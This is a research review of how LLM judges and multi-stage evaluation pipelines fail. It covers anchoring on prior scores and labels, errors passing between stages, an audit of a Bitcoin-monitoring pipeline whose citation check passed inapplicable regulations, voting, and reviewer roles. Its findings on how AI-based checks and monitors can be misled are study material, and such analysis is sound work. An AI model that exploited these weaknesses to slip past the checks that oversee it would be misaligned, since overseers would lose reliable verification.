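The translators sometimes accepted bad suggestions. When Riley and colleagues planted false errors, the translators left 13% of them unchanged in one language pair and 25% in the other, and one person left 79%. But most translators caught most of the false errors, probably because a mark on particular words is easy to check, unlike a line such as "Prior score: 2", which doesn't point a judge to anything specific.

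Supplied scores can help model judges as well, if they are for something other than the work under review. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave judges a reference answer and its score. When that score was between 1 and 4, several judges tended to give the new response a similar score. The judges' scores were among the closest to human scores when the reference answer had earned full marks. A full-mark example shows the judge what a good answer looks like without suggesting a grade for the new response.

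### Warnings, step-by-step reasoning and separate checks

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two simple remedies with GPT-4.1. In one prompt, they told the model to analyse each criterion step by step before scoring. In the other, they warned it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision notices. They tested both prompts on one summary and on the compliance cases that the classifier had labelled correctly.

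| Prompt | Summary score without and with a prior score | Compliance accuracy without and with a wrong label | Correct verdicts changed to the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 → 3.82 | 76.3% → 68.5% | 17 of 167 |
| Step by step | 4.46 → 3.83 | 68.0% → 62.6% | 20 of 149 |
| Warning | 4.50 → 4.04 | 74.4% → 74.4% | 7 of 163 |

Neither remedy reduced the score drop on the summary. Step-by-step reasoning increased it from 0.43 to 0.63 points, because it raised the score without metadata and left the score with metadata almost unchanged. With the warning, it no longer mattered whether the prior score was 1 or 3.9, but showing the judge a prior score still lowered the grade by 0.46 points.

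The warning worked better on the compliance cases, where the wrong label caused no net loss of accuracy. It worked less well on the cases that the classifier had got wrong, where GPT-4.1 corrected 29.7% of the errors without the label and 22.5% with both the label and the warning. Since the summary test used a single text, these results don't establish which kinds of task a warning suits.

A warning can also make a judge ignore correct information. In a separate test, Brown and colleagues added a line to Sonnet 4.6's instructions saying that any earlier review might be unreliable. The share of correct verdicts that the expert's note overturned fell from 18% to 5%, but the share of wrong verdicts that it corrected also fell, from 30% to 12%. Across all four judges, about a third of the helpful changes had come from the note prompting the judge to make a decisive check it had previously skipped.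 Requiring Sonnet to cite evidence for every requirement reduced the harmful changes only to 16%.

In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) found the same trade-off with official-looking records instead of opinions. Their judges had to catch answers citing an outdated internet standard. The judges always saw the titles, dates and summaries of both the old standard and its replacement. In some runs they also saw a line from a record of which standards were in force. For 24 outdated standards, Shah and colleagues had deleted the replacement from the record, so the line wrongly described the old standard as current.

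| Judge | Caught with no record | Caught with the faulty record | Caught with the faulty record and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

A warning that the record might be incomplete restored most of the lost catches for three of the four judges. But it also brought back false alarms about older standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 8 of 48 such standards with no record, none with the faulty record, and 8 again with the warning, although the record was correct about all 48. The warning seems to have made GPT-5.5 disregard the record instead of weighing it against the documents. Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was literally true, restored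 few of the catches.

Checking an earlier claim in a separate call may work better than warning the judge about it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) examines models that look for security flaws in code using notes from an automatic analysis tool. Telling the models to distrust the notes gave unreliable results. A separate call that checked each note against the code and passed its finding to the main judge worked better. Leaving a disproved note in the prompt, marked as contradicted by the code, also worked better than deleting it.

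This approach needs a claim that another call can check. For the revised ibuprofen reply, a developer could replace "Prior score: 2" with the earlier judge's specific complaint, such as "doesn't mention the interaction with lisinopril". One call could check whether the revision fixes that problem, and the final judge could be given the result without the old score.

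## Errors that pass from stage to stage

A judge that reads another call's findings can be wrong because of a mistake made before it started. Suppose a clinic checks chatbot replies like the one about ibuprofen with a four-part pipeline:

1. An evidence stage reads the patient's medical file and copies out the passages that matter for the advice.
2. A judge reads the reply and those passages, and decides whether the advice is safe.
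3. A gate checks whether the passages support the judge's verdict, and cancels the verdict if they don't.
4. A fixed rule flags every reply that recommends a drug on a list of risky ones, whatever the judge decided.

Each later part can correct an earlier mistake, but it can also turn a right result into a wrong one.

### When a second stage helps

Let e be the share of cases that the first stage gets wrong. A second stage corrects a share r of the wrong results and damages a share d of the right ones. The final errors are the wrong results it failed to correct, e(1 − r), plus the right ones it damaged, (1 − e)d. The final error rate is therefore

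e(1 − r) + (1 − e)d,

which is lower than e only if er is greater than (1 − e)d.

Suppose a second judge corrects 50% of the first judge's wrong verdicts and changes 5% of the right ones to wrong. If the first judge is wrong on 400 of 2,000 replies, the second corrects 200 of those and adds 80 errors among the other 1,600, so errors fall from 400 to 280. If the first judge is wrong on only 100 replies, the second corrects 50 and adds 95 errors among the other 1,900, so errors rise from 100 to 145. The second judge's rates are the same in both cases, but a better first judge leaves it fewer errors to correct and more right verdicts to get wrong.

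The break-even point is a first-stage error rate of d/(r + d), or 9.1% in this example. Repeating the second stage moves the error rate toward that value, whether it starts above or below it. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the equivalent limit for a model that keeps revising its answer to one question and is given only the latest version. The limit holds if r and d stay the same in every round.

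Two experiments on mathematical problems measured these rates. *BiVerify* (2026) describes a method for checking and revising solutions. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had a small Gemini model solve 100 problems and revise any solution that a reviewer rejected.

| Second stage | First-stage error | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers damaged | Final error |
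|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BiVerify* | 54.4% | 261 of 647 | 22 of 543 | 34.3% |
| Tanveer, review by the same model | 48% | 9 of 48 | 3 of 52 | 42% |
| Tanveer, review by a different model | 48% | 12 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 36% |

All three second stages lowered the error rate, although the reduction from same-model review was not statistically significant. But the first stages were wrong about half the time, which left many errors to correct. If same-model review kept correcting wrong answers and changing right answers to wrong ones at the same rates, it would add more errors than it removed when the solver's error rate was below about 24%.

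The damage rate also depends on how often the solver changes its answer after a bad review. The same-model reviewer rejected 18 of the 52 correct solutions, but the solver kept its answer in 15 of those cases and changed the other three to wrong answers. If all 18 had become wrong, the final error rate would have been 57%, worse than with no review.

A weak second stage can do a lot of harm when the first is already excellent. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, had three models answer programming questions in sequence, each seeing the question and the previous model's answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone got 99.2% right. When a Claude Sonnet model and then GPT-4o revised Gemini's answers, only 71.7% were right. Reversing the order, so that Gemini answered last, brought accuracy back to 99.2%. Accuracy was also 99.2% with Gemini first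 when the handoff had a fixed structure and the last model saw both earlier answers, so putting Gemini first did not by itself cause the loss.

Warnings about long pipelines are often based on the assumption that no stage corrects earlier errors. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) calculates that three judges in sequence, each 85% accurate, have a 39% chance of at least one error. The formula gives the same number if r is 0, meaning that later judges correct nothing, and each later judge makes 15% of the still-correct results wrong, so the error rate rises from 15% to 28% to 39%. A pipeline whose later stages can correct mistakes may do much better.

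### What a filter removes

A later stage, like a call that answers a sub-question, can't correct a mistake if it isn't given the material that would reveal it. If the evidence stage leaves out an old kidney problem, nothing in the input to the judge or the gate shows that it is missing.

The evidence filter therefore limits the accuracy of the whole pipeline. Suppose the filter keeps the decisive passage 90% of the time, and the judge is right in 98% of cases when it has the passage and in 50% when it has to guess. Overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 93.2%. A judge that was always right when it had the passage would raise this only to 95%. Improving the filter to 99% with the original judge would raise it to 97.5%.

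Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, measured this kind of loss in judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 judged which of two answers was better in 1,500 comparisons that people had already decided. They did this either in a single call, which listed evidence from both answers and then chose, or in two calls, where the first wrote down the evidence and the second chose from that record without seeing the question or the answers. Splitting the work into two calls lowered agreement with people's choices from 76.0% to 71.7% for Claude and from 75.6% to 70.0% for GPT-5. It also made the judges change their choice more often when the answers swapped places, by 9.5 percentage points for Claude and 8.0 for GPT-5.

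Listing evidence did not by itself reduce agreement with people, since the single call that did so agreed with them about as often as an ordinary judge did. But the two-call design changed several things at once, so the absence of the original answers from the second call may not explain the whole drop in agreement. Singh recommends giving the final judge both the record and the original answers, though the experiment did not test a second call that had both.

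*Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when later stages get the original material back. The pipeline solved 120 mathematical word problems in four stages: extract the facts, set up the calculation, compute, and format the answer. Bu and colleagues inserted a false step and a wrong answer into the first stage's output on every problem. They ran the pipeline once with later stages receiving only the previous stage's output, and once with those stages also receiving the original problem.

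| Model | One direct call | Pipeline, no fault | Pipeline with fault | Pipeline with fault, problem shown again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3% | 56.7% | 20.8% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7% | 69.2% | 20.0% | 57.5% |
| Phi-4 | 77.5% | 83.3% | 19.2% | 58.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 36.7% |

Showing the problem again roughly tripled accuracy after a fault. For Qwen3-14B, showing it only to the stage right after the fault produced most of the gain, raising accuracy from 20.8% to 53.3%. The gain disappeared when Bu and colleagues replaced every word of the problem with a blank, so it came from the problem's content. They also added an inspector to check the work, but on the two Qwen models it changed no answers when it couldn't see the problem.

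The later stages recovered largely by solving the problem again, which a single call does anyway. Even without a fault, one direct call beat the strict pipeline on three of the four models, and the difference on Phi-4 was too small to be certain. These were small models with their reasoning mode switched off, and repeating a word problem at each stage adds little text. But sending a 70-page medical file to every stage would remove much of the reason for having an evidence stage.

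### Errors that become harder to recognise

An error can also change form as later stages build on it. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) give the example of a false cost figure for Boeing, $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. An analyst stage uses it to calculate an 8.3% rise in costs, and a writer stage explains the rise by supply-chain problems. A reviewer stage with no source documents then approves the explanation because it is consistent.

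Researchers inserted 346 false figures into the first stage of a pipeline that writes financial reports. Without the source documents, GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the errors in the first stage's output but only 50.9% in the final report.

They also tested a program that checked the figures against reference data, either once at the end or after every handoff. False figures survived 60.7% of the time with no check, 58.4% with one check at the end, and 16.2% with a check after every handoff. The check after the first stage caught 75.4% of the errors, nearly as many as all the checks together (76.9%).

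The comparison exaggerates the advantage of checking early, because the check at the end could only report errors, while the earlier ones passed corrections to the next stage. Even then, in about a third of the cases that the earlier checks caught, the next stage dropped the false figure without putting in the right one.

Checking only the format of each stage's output is much weaker than also checking its content. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) describes a pipeline whose outputs kept to the required format even as worse evidence made the stages less successful.

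### An audit of a cryptocurrency monitor

When several parts can each change a result, the part that explains a decision may not be the part that made it. In *Who Makes the Decision?*, Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited a pipeline that looks for illicit Bitcoin transactions. Two detection models score each transaction and the wallets linked to it. An investigator agent gathers evidence, and a compliance agent retrieves passages from financial regulations. A language-model judge then decides whether to flag the transaction and writes a justification that cites the regulations. A gate cancels the flag if the cited passages don't support it. Finally, a fixed rule flags any transaction linked to a wallet with a risk score of at least 0.90, even if the judge cleared the transaction.

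Chaughule and colleagues replaced the parts' outputs with neutral ones to find out which part determined the pipeline's decisions. A neutral judge abstains, a neutral gate lets everything through, and a neutral rule never fires. They tried every combination of real and neutral outputs on the same evidence and recorded how often the pipeline flagged each case. A part's credit is the change in the chance of a flag when its real output replaces the neutral one, averaged over every order in which the parts could be switched on. This average is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint result among the members of a group.

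Suppose the judge flags a transaction, the gate cancels the flag and the rule doesn't fire. Switching on the judge adds a flag if the gate is still off, but changes nothing if the gate is already on. The judge's credit is therefore +0.5, the gate's is -0.5 and the rule's is 0. They add up to 0 because the full pipeline doesn't flag the transaction.

| Cases | Fixed rule | Judge | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
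| All 120 | +0.554 | +0.119 | -0.087 |
| 80 licit transactions | +0.444 | +0.179 | -0.130 |
| 40 transactions linked to illicit wallets | +0.775 | 0 | 0 |

The full pipeline flagged a case with an average probability of 0.587, and the fixed rule accounted for about 94% of that result. The judge added only false alarms, most of which the gate cancelled. Removing the judge would have changed few decisions, although an analyst who read its justification could easily have thought that the judge had made them.

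A flag credited to the rule can still be wrong. Only 8 of the 40 transactions linked to illicit wallets were illicit themselves, and the rule fired on 4 of those 8. On a separate set of cases, the rule was responsible for every flag the pipeline raised. The pipeline flagged 12 of 26 illicit transactions and 18 of 48 licit ones, which is barely better than chance.

The citations were also poor evidence of careful judgment. In one test, Chaughule and colleagues used written cases with clear facts and replaced the relevant regulations with ones that didn't apply. The standard judge, Llama 3.1 8B, still flagged 90% of the violations, compared with 100% under the right regulations. In 50 of its 123 flags under the wrong regulations, it quoted an inapplicable regulation word for word. All those quotations passed the pipeline's citation check, which only confirmed that the text existed.

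The judge seemed to do nothing in the first runs because the server was silently cutting prompts that exceeded its context limit. When Chaughule and colleagues repeated the runs with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the judge returned no verdict in 70% of cases. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, it returned a verdict in all 120. The pipeline still flagged transactions in both conditions because the fixed rule didn't need the judge, so counting flags would not have revealed the fault.

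### The risk score behind the evidence

The judge's prompt included the detection model's risk score for the transaction. To measure how much the judge relied on this score, Chaughule and colleagues raised it from 0.10 to 0.90 without changing the evidence. The table shows how many percentage points this added to the share of cases flagged, for the written cases and for real Bitcoin transactions. The pipeline's own prompt included an instruction to match the verdict to a risk level based on the score, while a neutral prompt described the score as an uncertain estimate.

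| Judge | Written cases, pipeline prompt | Written cases, neutral prompt | Bitcoin, pipeline prompt | Bitcoin, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 96 | 48 | 100 | 57 |
| Llama 70B | 15 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 7B | 86 | 9 | 100 | 13 |
| Qwen 14B | 42 | 10 | 100 | 0 |

On the Bitcoin transactions, the score alone decided the verdict under the pipeline prompt, partly because that was the instruction. Following the score was also fairly sensible there, because the dataset describes transactions by anonymous numerical features that a language model can't interpret, and the detector that produced the score had an AUROC of 0.87. Qwen 14B's zero doesn't show independence, since it never flagged anything under the neutral prompt.

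Following a score from an earlier stage is harder to defend when the facts are clear. When the score contradicted the facts of a written case, Llama 8B followed the wrong score in 96% of calls under the pipeline prompt, and Llama 70B did so in 16%. As in the experiments on prior scores, the models could give the earlier score more weight than the evidence.

The score's effect on the judge barely changed the pipeline's final decisions. Changing the score the judge saw moved the final flag rate by only 3.7 points with Llama 8B and not at all with Qwen 14B, because the gate rejected almost all the judge's flags. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) makes the related point that an evaluation's validity depends on both the judge and the rule that uses its score. The same biased judge may do much more damage in one pipeline than in another.

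Hiding the score from the judge did not make Qwen 14B's errors independent of it. Qwen flagged 72% of licit transactions with high scores but only 37% of those with low scores. Llama 8B, also judging without the score, flagged every case.

The evidence still contained traces of the scores, because the investigator had seen them and had worked differently on high-scoring cases. A simple statistical model could predict from the form of the evidence whether a licit case had a high or low score, with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.49 when the labels were shuffled. The most useful predictors were the number of wallet lookups, the number of tool errors and whether the investigator had reached its step limit.

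The same could happen at the clinic if a cheap model marks the ibuprofen reply as "high risk". The evidence stage may then search harder for warnings and return six of them. Deleting the label before the excerpts reach the judge doesn't restore the reassuring passages that the evidence stage never searched for. An independent verdict would need evidence gathered without the label.

The audit covers one pipeline in depth, with fairly small open models and few illicit cases. Chaughule and colleagues also briefly tested two other published systems. In both, a fixed component again decided the result and the language model wrote about it. In one, a detection model selects suspicious computer activity and a language model writes a report on it. Given 8 malicious and 18 harmless samples, the language model described all 26 as attacks. But these tests used Llama 8B instead of the models the systems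 were designed for.

### How much errors grow among agents

In a larger experiment, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of agents with a single agent. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with the same tools and the same budget of reasoning tokens. In some teams, the agents worked separately and their results were joined without being compared. In others, the agents reported to a coordinator that checked their work, and in the rest they discussed their answers with each other.

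Kim and colleagues report that separate agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and coordinated agents by a factor of 4.4. These figures estimate, from the agents' logs, how much extra work came from failures of coordination, not how many results were wrong. The rate of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. Separate agents completed 37.0% of tasks, coordinated agents 46.3% and a single agent 46.6%. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, the amplification figure by itself did not significantly predict performance.

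The kind of task mattered much more than these averages suggest. On financial analysis, coordinated teams succeeded 63.1% of the time and single agents 34.9%. Agents could study company filings, news and operations separately, and the coordinator could combine their findings. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, single agents succeeded 56.8% of the time and the teams 17.0 to 34.6%. Building a wall, for example, took three short steps, each dependent on the one before. A team assigned separate agents to look up the recipe, check the materials and build the wall, and spent much of its budget on messages.

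Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This is roughly what the correction formula would predict, since a better first attempt leaves less to correct. However, Kim and colleagues attribute it mainly to coordination overhead, and their agents were carrying out tasks rather than judging them.

Errors can also accumulate when all the work stays in one context. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that models make more mistakes when their context contains their own earlier ones. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning before each answer reduced it.

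### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) describe a system called MAKER that divides a task into the smallest possible steps and votes on each one. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER made every move correctly using GPT-4.1-mini, an inexpensive model without a reasoning mode.

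Each call received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each call is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right answer with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Suppose p is 99.9%. Without voting, a million steps would almost certainly include about a thousand errors. Requiring a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of completing every step correctly, and requiring a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need few extra votes per step. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three.

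They also discarded answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, because the model's reasoning tended to have gone wrong when it produced them. This filter mattered mainly because the model sometimes repeated the same error on a step, and voting is poor at correcting repeated errors. One step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

Several conditions made this possible. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so no call had to work out how to divide the problem. The position of the disks contained everything the next call needed. A program could tell whether two answers were identical, and the right answer was the most likely one at every step. Errors on the same step were mostly independent. In two runs on a sample of 10,000 steps, the model never got the same step wrong in both runs.

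The pipelines that lost accuracy lacked one or more of these conditions. The four-stage pipeline for word problems passed on too little information and had no vote to stop a false step. In the Minecraft tasks, the agents had to coordinate dependent steps by exchanging messages, and nobody had given them a suitable division of the work. In the cryptocurrency monitor, the judge's input already reflected the risk score, so the score would have influenced every repeated vote in the same way.

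Voting can make a step less accurate. If a judge answers an ambiguous question correctly only 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the step's accuracy to 23%. Judges that share a mistake cause the same problem, both here and when a panel votes on a verdict in parallel.

At the clinic, voting would suit a step such as copying drug names and doses from a file, where one answer is clearly right and the model usually produces it. It would help less with judging whether the reply explains the risks clearly enough. If the evidence stage never opened a page, voting wouldn't help, because none of the voting calls would include that page.

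## Reviewers with separate roles or fresh contexts

The clinic's pipeline gives each call a different job, but a developer can also have several calls each review the whole ibuprofen reply. Suppose the chatbot checks its own reply and finds nothing wrong, and then a new call acting as a sceptical pharmacist finds a fault. The developer can't tell from this result whether the pharmacist role, the different context or simply the second check made the difference.

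Each of these changes could matter by itself:

- **A fresh context** removes the author's reasoning. The original conversation contains the chatbot's reasons for recommending ibuprofen, and a model that reads them again may accept them again.
- **A role** directs attention. A pharmacist role may make the model look for drug interactions, but a model that has instructions to find faults may also report faults that don't exist.
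- **An extra opinion** adds computation. A second attempt may catch something by luck, even with the same prompt.

### Hiding the draft from the checker

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of the effect of context alone. In the study, Llama 65B drafted an answer, wrote questions to check it, answered those questions and revised the draft. For example, if a draft list of politicians born in New York includes Hillary Clinton, the model asks where she was born.

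The model answered the checking questions either in the same prompt as the draft, in one separate prompt without the draft, or in a separate prompt for each question.

| Test | Draft, no checking | Same prompt as draft | One separate prompt | One prompt per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists from Wikidata, precision | 17% | 29% | 36% | 32% |
| Lists from Wikipedia categories, precision | 12% | 15% | 21% | 22% |
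| Biographies, FActScore | 55.9 | 60.8 | not tested | 63.7 |

Hiding the draft helped on all three tests, which fits the idea that a model tends to repeat a mistake in its context. Separating the questions from each other made little consistent difference. The two list tests had only 56 and 55 questions. Checking also removed some correct names. On the Wikidata lists, the average number of correct names fell from 0.59 to about 0.4, while wrong names fell from 2.95 to less than 1.

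On the biographies, separate prompts added 2.9 points to the score. Having the model then compare each answer with the draft and mark inconsistencies added another 7.7. This comparison required showing the model the draft again, so the best version hid the draft only while the model answered the questions.

### Fresh sessions and planted errors

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested fresh contexts for whole reviews. Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten pieces of code, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in total. One error made a function that counts business days include Saturdays. The same model then reviewed every text three times under each of four conditions.

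| Review | What the reviewer sees | Complaints per text | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | The text only | 4.5 | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | The full conversation | 5.6 | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session with background | The text and the request that produced it | 4.3 | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The full conversation and the first review | 5.5 | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

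Precision here is the share of complaints that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer finds. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R). If a reviewer makes ten complaints and three of them identify three of the five planted errors, precision is 30%, recall is 60% and F1 is 40%. The ordinary average would be 45%, but F1 gives more weight to the lower number, so a reviewer can't get a high score by complaining about everything.

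In the first version of the paper, Song reported that fresh-context review beat all three alternatives and that the ranking held in all three runs. Song withdrew most of this in the updated version. Fresh-context review came first only in the first run, with an F1 of 37.2%. It scored 25.0% in the second run, behind a single same-session review, and 23.7% in the third, behind the reviewer with background.

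Song also excluded one run of the single same-session review because 92% of its complaint descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so Song couldn't confirm that they were unedited model output. The run's unusually low F1 of 19.4% had made fresh-context review look better. Without that run, fresh-context review's lead was not significant over a single same-session review (p = 0.26) or over the reviewer with background (p = 0.057). Only its lead over a second same-session review was robust (p = 0.004).

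Even that result doesn't isolate the effect of context. The fresh reviewer read the text once, while the other was reviewing it a second time and could see its own first list of complaints. The comparison that changes only the session, with one review each, showed no significant difference. Language may also have affected the results. The texts and the same-session reviews were in Korean, but reviewers in new sessions wrote in English. Writing in English might have improved their reasoning, or lowered their scores when a program matched their complaints to Korean descriptions of the errors.

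The reviewer with background did no better than the one that saw only the text, but many of the planted errors, such as the Saturday bug, were visible in the text itself. The main risk in the ibuprofen reply depends on the man's message, so a fresh reviewer should receive that message even if it doesn't get the chatbot's reasoning.

### What a second review adds

A follow-up, *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026), used the same 30 texts to test whether a second round improves a fresh-context review. Almost all the reviews were now in Korean, which removed the language difference. In two of the conditions, the second reviewer saw questions based on the first review, with or without answers from a new call playing the author. In another, it saw only the text.

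| Reviews | Planted errors found, of 5 | False complaints | Repeated complaints | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fresh review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 1.43 | 37.6% |
| Two, the second with questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 3.27 | 29.3% |
| Two, the second with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 3.70 | 30.3% |
| Two independent reviews | 3.10 | 9.70 | 5.60 | 26.3% |

The F1 for one review is higher than in the first paper because Song improved the program that matches complaints to errors. In every condition, a second review found a few more errors but added many more false complaints. Song concludes that one round is best, and attributes the decline in later rounds to pressure to find more errors, which leads a reviewer to invent some once it has found the obvious ones.

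That explanation can't account for the increase with two independent reviews, because the second reviewer didn't know about the first. If one review contains about 5.2 false complaints, two separate ones should contain up to 10.5. The observed total was 9.7, so the increase probably comes from adding two lists together.

When two independent reviewers find the same error, the scoring also counts the second report against precision, although a developer could merge the two. With duplicates removed, the averages in the table give an F1 of about 41% for one review and 35% for two independent ones. One review still scores higher, but the gap is about half as large.

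Whether a second review is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error could do. When the second reviewer was given questions and answers, it made about nine new false complaints for every new error it found. A programmer might not want to read all of those complaints, but a clinic might accept nine unnecessary checks to catch one dangerous piece of advice.

Showing the second reviewer the discussion also led it to complain about the author's answers instead of the text. In one case from a pilot, where the prompt asked it to check the answers too, three of its four new complaints were about them. A revised prompt told the reviewer to treat the answers only as reference, but false complaints per text fell just slightly, from 11.4 to 10.5.

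### Strict and lenient judges

Roles have little effect on a capable judge when it has an answer key. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave small models a question, the correct answer and a student's solution, and asked whether the solution was right. They then repeated the test with six roles, including a strict judge, a lenient judge and one concerned with safety. Each condition had 64,824 judgments.

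With quick one-word verdicts, Qwen3-14B was 89.5% accurate without a role and 89.3% to 89.4% accurate with each of the six roles. Roles affected the accuracy of weaker judges more. The lenient role lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 86.8% to 76.6%, and the strict role lowered Phi-4-mini's from 87.6% to 75.7% when it reasoned at length. Individual verdicts may have changed more than these accuracy figures show.

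Adding opinions helped very little on this task. The best panel of three judges reached 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

Roles matter much more when the judge has to decide how good something is. *Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team, tested this on 600 Korean essays and 700 news summaries that people had scored from 1 to 5. Each comparison kept the model, text and rubric the same. Either one judge worked alone in a neutral or strict role, or two copies of the model scored the text separately and then read each other's scores and reasons for four rounds. The pair's final scores were averaged. The table shows averages over six fairly small models. The error is the root-mean-square difference from the human scores, which gives large misses extra weight.

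| Judge | Essays: mean score | Essays: error | Summaries: mean score | Summaries: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.49 | – | 4.29 | – |
| One ordinary judge | 3.35 | 0.64 | 3.94 | 0.68 |
| One strict judge | 2.73 | 0.97 | 3.67 | 0.88 |
| Two neutral judges | 3.25 | 0.73 | 3.96 | 0.69 |
| One strict and one lenient judge | 2.90 | 0.94 | 3.83 | 0.81 |

The strict role alone lowered essay scores by 0.6 points. Part of the drop came from the judge following a stricter scoring rule, because the prompt told it to assume that the essay had flaws and to give 3 or less without specific evidence of quality. The role barely changed the order of the essays, since the strict judge's ranking agreed with the human ranking about as well as the ordinary judge's did (Spearman correlations of 0.499 and 0.504).

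When the strict judge was paired with a lenient one, their final average was well below the midpoint between the scores strict and lenient judges gave alone, so the strict judge had more influence on the result. Hiding the numerical scores and sharing only the reasons made agreement with people worse, so the drop doesn't seem to come from the anchoring on earlier scores described above.

Song and colleagues attribute most of the damage to the unequal roles, because two neutral judges came close to the single judge's scores. But discussion between the neutral judges used more computation without improving the scores, and on the essays their ranking agreed with people less well than the single judge's, at 0.451 compared with 0.504.

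### A critic with instructions to disagree

Another common design pairs a judge with a critic. In *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a judge chose the better of two responses, and a critic then attacked that choice. The prompt encouraged the critic to reach a different verdict from the judge's, whichever response the judge had chosen, whereas a debater argues for one answer throughout. The judge could then keep or change its verdict, and the exchange ran for up to three rounds.

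Ma and colleagues measured how often the final verdict stayed the same after a change that shouldn't matter, such as swapping the order of the responses. On one benchmark, with DeepSeek-V3 in both roles, the verdict stayed the same after a swap 82.1% of the time before the critic responded, 71.5% after the first round, and 71.7% after two more rounds. Consistency fell after the first round for every pairing of models and every kind of change they tested.

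Part of this drop may also be noise rather than bias, because a longer exchange leaves more room for random variation. Consistency doesn't measure accuracy. The experiment had no neutral second reviewer, so it can't separate the effect of the instruction to disagree from the effect of any second opinion.

Ma and colleagues also tested a critic modified so that the order of the responses couldn't affect it. After three rounds with this critic, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts stayed the same 83.1% of the time when the responses were swapped, compared with 79.3% without a critic and 64.8% with an ordinary copy of itself as the critic. The ordinary critic may therefore have passed on its own sensitivity to order.

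In a safer setup, several judges gave independent verdicts, without having to oppose anyone, and a final judge read them. Consistency mostly stayed within about 2 points of a single judge's, and with four verdicts to read, the final judge was often less affected by order than a judge working alone.

### How often false complaints rise

An instruction can encourage a model to find fault without assigning it a role. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked models whether short programs met their requirements. On average, the models rejected 41.9% of the programs labelled correct when asked only for a verdict, and 60.7% when also asked for an explanation and a fix.

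Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. With the same programs and scoring, the rates were much lower, but the richer prompt still raised the rate by more than a third, from 14.9% to 20.3%.

Farrag then checked the programs' labels with stronger tests and removed the mislabeled ones. On the remaining programs, which now included Java versions, the models rejected 10.6% of the correct ones when they gave only a verdict, 14.0% when they added an explanation, and 16.0% when they added both an explanation and a fix. The share of faulty programs they accepted fell only from 1.0% to 0.8%.

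Some of these false alarms were real faults. Farrag ran more unusual inputs and found defects in 79 programs that had passed the first check. A systematic check of the rejected programs confirmed 39 new defects, and a reviewer had already named 29 of them. With corrected labels, false rejections rose only from 3.7% to 5.9%. The same problem may affect Song's experiments, where a complaint about a real error counts as false if the error wasn't planted.

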